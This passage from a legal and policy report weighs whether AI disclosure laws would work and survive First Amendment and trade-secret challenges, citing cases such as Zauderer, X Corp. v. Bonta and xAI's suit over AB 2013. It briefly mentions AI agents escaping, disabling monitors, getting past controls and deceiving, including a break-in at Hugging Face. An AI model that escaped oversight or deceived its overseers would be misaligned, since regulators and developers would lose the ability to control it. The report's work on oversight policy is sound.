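Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organisation notices their changed behaviour and responds. Restaurant hygiene grades fit this well because diners see the grade in the window while choosing where to eat, and owners notice when they lose customers. Romanosky and colleagues cite research by Jin and Leslie in which published grades raised inspection scores and reduced foodborne illness. Christensen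 and colleagues note that Jin and Leslie also found inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cut-off for a better grade, so part of the rise in scores was probably due to lenient scoring.

Officials would be the users of confidential AI filings. Fung, Graham and Weil's reasoning suggests that a filing should arrive when an official has a decision to make, such as whether to inspect a company, renew its registration or let a paused training run resume. A quarterly summary that does not inform a decision is more like the unread mortgage papers.

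### California's expert report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed past industries and was available to California's lawmakers when they passed SB 53. Governor Newsom had asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead the review in September 2024, and it was published in June 2025. The report recommended public transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events, but did not endorse any bill.

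Bommasani and colleagues' central idea is "trust but verify". They conclude from the history of consumer products and energy that the government should use companies' expertise but have independent ways to check their safety claims. For example, cigarette makers had evidence that smoking causes cancer long before they admitted it, and regulators who depended on their public statements would have been badly misled. They also conclude from the early internet that design choices made at the start are hard to reverse. They therefore want lawmakers to consider forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons instead of waiting for proof of harm.

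Tobacco is a strong example of companies knowing more than they disclose, which is also the situation in automated research. It is much weaker evidence that disclosure laws work, because a historical case has no comparison group, and someone who picked the false alarm in Portland instead would draw a gloomier lesson. The report drew on consumer products, so it is unsurprising that its recommendation on harmful events also concerns what happens after deployment. SB 53 went further by requiring summaries of risk from internal use.

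### From mines to AI research

Investors helped make mines safer, and consumers can act on a data breach notice, but neither group would see confidential figures on research automation. Even if investors saw them, they might reward the company with the most automation, whereas few mining shareholders wanted more accidents. The effect of a law that requires confidential filings therefore depends on what the government does with them.

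The drinking-water result suggests one way around this, since suppliers seem to have improved without much outside pressure. Compiling the figures might similarly lead a developer's managers to notice that staff were reading less of the agents' output over time. But water suppliers knew what counted as a violation because each contaminant had a legal limit, and developers have no such standard for human review. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure their automation already, so they may have had much of this benefit, and a mandate would do more at companies that measure little.

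Officials have a mixed record of acting on disclosures. Notifying regulators appears to have reduced identity theft, but states failed to pass on many water violations, and nobody in government acted on the alarming figures for Portland, which a few questions to the plant might have corrected. If officials don't read a confidential filing, nobody outside the agency will know, whereas a journalist can still find a public one. The agency's staff and powers therefore matter more when filings are confidential.

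The small number of AI developers helps because officials could visit every company, which was never possible with 46,900 water suppliers. But it also means researchers probably won't be able to measure the effect of an AI disclosure law as Christensen and colleagues measured that of the mine rule. An 11% fall in incidents across five companies would be indistinguishable from chance.

The harm is also difficult to count. In other industries, researchers could add up injuries or violations, but the AI laws aim mainly at catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose automated research carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a disclosure law reduced it by a tenth. The law would prevent one catastrophe every thousand years on average, which could make it well worth having, but no study could detect the effect. Evaluators would instead have to count escapes, disabled monitors and serious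 defects that reviewers missed. To judge whether its rules worked, a regulator would need companies to search their logs for such events from before the rules began. Otherwise, it could not distinguish more incidents from better reporting.

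## Court rulings on compelled disclosure and trade secrets

The rules for mines, water suppliers and stolen data all required companies to disclose information to the public. A similar rule for AI developers would face two constitutional objections. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. Neither objection rules out a disclosure law, but a law that requires confidential filings is easier to defend than one that requires public reports.

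### How closely courts look

In a First Amendment case, much depends on which of three tests the judges apply.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about what a business sells | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going much further than it needs to |
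| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about its own terms.

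The Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services and the subject was controversial. It also rejected a rule requiring unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although that disclosure was factual, the Court found the rule too burdensome and the harm it was meant to prevent purely hypothetical. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Both a state and an AI developer could therefore cite the case in their favour.

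Lawyers disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, calls the case "a radically different factual scenario" from a law on social media reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of any law that gives people accurate information about commercial products. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that confining *Zauderer* to advertising would also threaten common financial, environmental and health disclosures. The Supreme Court recently declined to reconsider the *Zauderer* test in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings.

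### Content moderation and drug prices

The most relevant recent rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned AB 587, a California law on large social media companies. Twice a year, each company had to tell the state attorney general whether and how its terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, according to excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. It also had to give statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category.

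The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, applying strict scrutiny and holding that these reports were probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that a company explaining how it defines hate speech is taking a position on a political controversy, using categories the state chose. The court suggested that California could ask whether a company moderates certain categories without making it define them publicly. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) objects that the court's suggestions give legislators little guidance, because the court admitted they might be unconstitutional too.

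A year later, Oregon won a similar dispute in the Ninth Circuit. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) upheld the state's law requiring drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the ruling means that a report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. The AB 587 reports also went to the government, so a developer could still challenge a filing that asked for its opinions.

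### Emissions data and climate forecasts

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own sources (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from their suppliers, customers and other third parties (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

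The Ninth Circuit judges voted two to one to let SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 emissions reporting rules stand for now. They treated the emissions figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. It also relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

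The court held that the Scope 3 rule and all of SB 261 probably fail strict scrutiny. Scope 3 figures depend on data that other companies hold, or on industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court considered these to be subjective judgements on a politically contested subject.

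Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The ruling addresses only which claims are likely to succeed, and a full trial could change the result. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the Scope 3 rule. The statute provides that it can, which should help California.

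### xAI's challenge

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the training data for any system they offer to Californians. The summary covers at least 12 topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size and whether any of it is synthetic. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

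On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block AB 2013. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he distinguished the law from a requirement to report to the government because it makes companies address the public directly. Such a law normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that the speech was probably commercial, since the summaries help people choose between AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, partly because neither side had yet produced much evidence on whether the law demands more than it needs to.

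xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The court's reasoning could matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Even if California wins, companies would have a better basis for later lawsuits if the court applies intermediate scrutiny than if it applies the *Zauderer* test.

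### A compute share, a risk assessment and an incident

Suppose a state required developers to publish the share of their research computing power that AI agents use autonomously. The figure would resemble Scope 1 emissions, because it describes the company's own past operations and the company need not say whether it is good or bad. Deciding which work counts as autonomous takes some judgement, but much less political judgement than defining hate speech.

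The state would have more trouble showing that the figure is commercial speech. Bernal's reasoning about customers choosing between products does not apply to models that no customer can use, and those internal models are the main reason for wanting the figure. The state would probably have to argue instead that investors need the figure, as California did with emissions. Investors in AI companies plausibly care how much research AI agents do, but that argument would be harder to make if the legislature had talked only about preventing catastrophes. The state would also have to show that disclosure works, and there is no AI equivalent of the emissions studies. The results of disclosure rules for mines and drinking water might help, though a judge could find those industries too different.

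Some extensions of the duty would be legally riskier. Requiring a developer to report how much AI research its customers do with its models would resemble Scope 3 emissions reporting. A developer that had to declare publicly whether its human oversight was "meaningful" would be assessing itself on a contested question.

Of the three duties, publishing a risk assessment is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A company that estimates the chance of its agents escaping and causing mass casualties is making a prediction about a disputed subject, much as SB 261 required companies to do. A challenger could liken SB 53's public risk summaries to SB 261's reports. It could also call the risks hypothetical, as the Chamber of Progress did when Newsom signed SB 53.

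California could reasonably answer that SB 53 asks companies to assess physical dangers from their own products. Such an assessment is closer to a safety warning than a forecast of future climate policy is. The company also writes its own summary of the assessment and can conclude that the risk is low. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the danger of agents escaping look less hypothetical, although it caused nothing like a catastrophe. A legislature could reduce the legal risk further by requiring companies to publish their tests and results, but give their overall judgement only in a confidential filing.

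Incident reports are the safest of the three if they go to officials. They mostly describe past events, and under *Stolfi* a factual report to the government should avoid strict scrutiny. A requirement to explain why an event qualifies is more open to challenge, because a developer might object to stating that an agent's deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The law could instead require developers to report what the agent did, which controls it got past and whom it affected, and let officials decide how to classify the event.

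Public incident reports would need similar care with labels. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which also produced the mine-safety disclosures. That part made companies say that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought this forced companies to confess moral responsibility for a war. Requiring companies to announce a "loss of control" might raise the same objection, but requiring them to give the date and the systems affected probably would not.

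### When disclosure takes a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the agency proposed to use and publish some of it.

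The Court's answer depended on the confidentiality rules in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies had notice from the statute that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell its products, so disclosing that data was not a taking. Even where disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could not stop it as long as it could sue for compensation.

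In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The law allowed the state's health department to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The judges in the majority did not all give the same reasons. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered the companies nothing of comparable value in return. They could already sell cigarettes there, and publication could destroy the value of recipes they had kept secret for decades.

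A state that made AI developers publish their training methods would face a strong claim under *Philip Morris*, but a compute share reveals much less. Anthropic already publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes its ratio of agent-workdays to human ones, so a rival would struggle to show that a similar total was a valuable secret. Sokhansanj makes the same point about xAI, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their training-data summaries without suing. A breakdown by project would be more sensitive, since it could show which research direction a company was prioritizing.

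xAI lost the first round of its takings claim because it described possible secrets in general terms. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown that its own were distinctive. It may do better with specific evidence. AB 2013 also covers models released since 2022, before the law existed, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen a takings claim. A law on research automation would be safer under *Monsanto* if it covered only future quarters and told companies in advance what it would publish.

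Redaction rules like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act protect trade secrets more than Oregon's drug-price law, which has an exception that lets the state release them in the public interest. Manufacturers argued that this exception was a taking, but the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim, as FindLaw reports. They had challenged the law as a whole, so a company might still win if the state published a particular valuable secret.

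### Public records requests

Confidential filings need protection from public records laws too. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the agency. For decades, most courts required proof that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court abandoned that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether that assurance is always necessary.

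Quarterly figures on research automation would probably qualify for FOIA's Exemption 4 if the agency promised to keep them private. The same exemption could protect what a developer told CAISI under H.R. 10180. It would not protect figures the company had already published, or automatically cover an examiner's own conclusions, because the agency did not obtain those from the company. A 2016 amendment also bars agencies from withholding a document unless they foresee some harm from releasing it. *Argus Leader* did not decide how that requirement applies to commercial information, because the newspaper's request predated the amendment.

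The exemption lets an agency withhold documents but does not require it to. A separate federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so a cautious official will usually withhold them. ARI's proposed exemption for filings under its plan would mainly remove doubt about whether they would be withheld. State law governs the disclosure of filings made to states, so SB 53 had to exempt its internal-use summaries from California's public records act.

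### Why drafters choose confidentiality

Legislators who want detailed figures therefore have good legal reasons to ask for them in private filings. Such filings face less First Amendment scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit and don't reveal secrets to competitors. They can also include predictions and self-criticism, which are the hardest things to require companies to publish.

The public would lose the chance to challenge the evidence. Outside researchers could not ask why one company's agents need so much less review than another's, and voters considering a ban on self-improving AI would have to rely on what companies chose to announce and any public summaries like those ARI proposes.

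A law could recover some of this by having the regulator publish its own assessment after reading the filings. The regulator could write, for example, that human review at a named company had fallen sharply over the past year. The First Amendment does not stop the government from stating its own view, and the company would not have to endorse it. Trade-secret law would still limit the detail, and the quality of the assessment would depend on the regulator's staff.

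No court appears to have decided whether the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 comply with the First Amendment. The rulings on content moderation, climate and training data leave this open because none concerned a developer's internal use of AI. Judges in New York and Illinois need not follow the Ninth Circuit's distinction between public reports and government filings, since both states are outside that circuit. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for rules of this kind and seem unlikely to sue over them, so a decision may have to wait until a less willing developer or a trade association sues.
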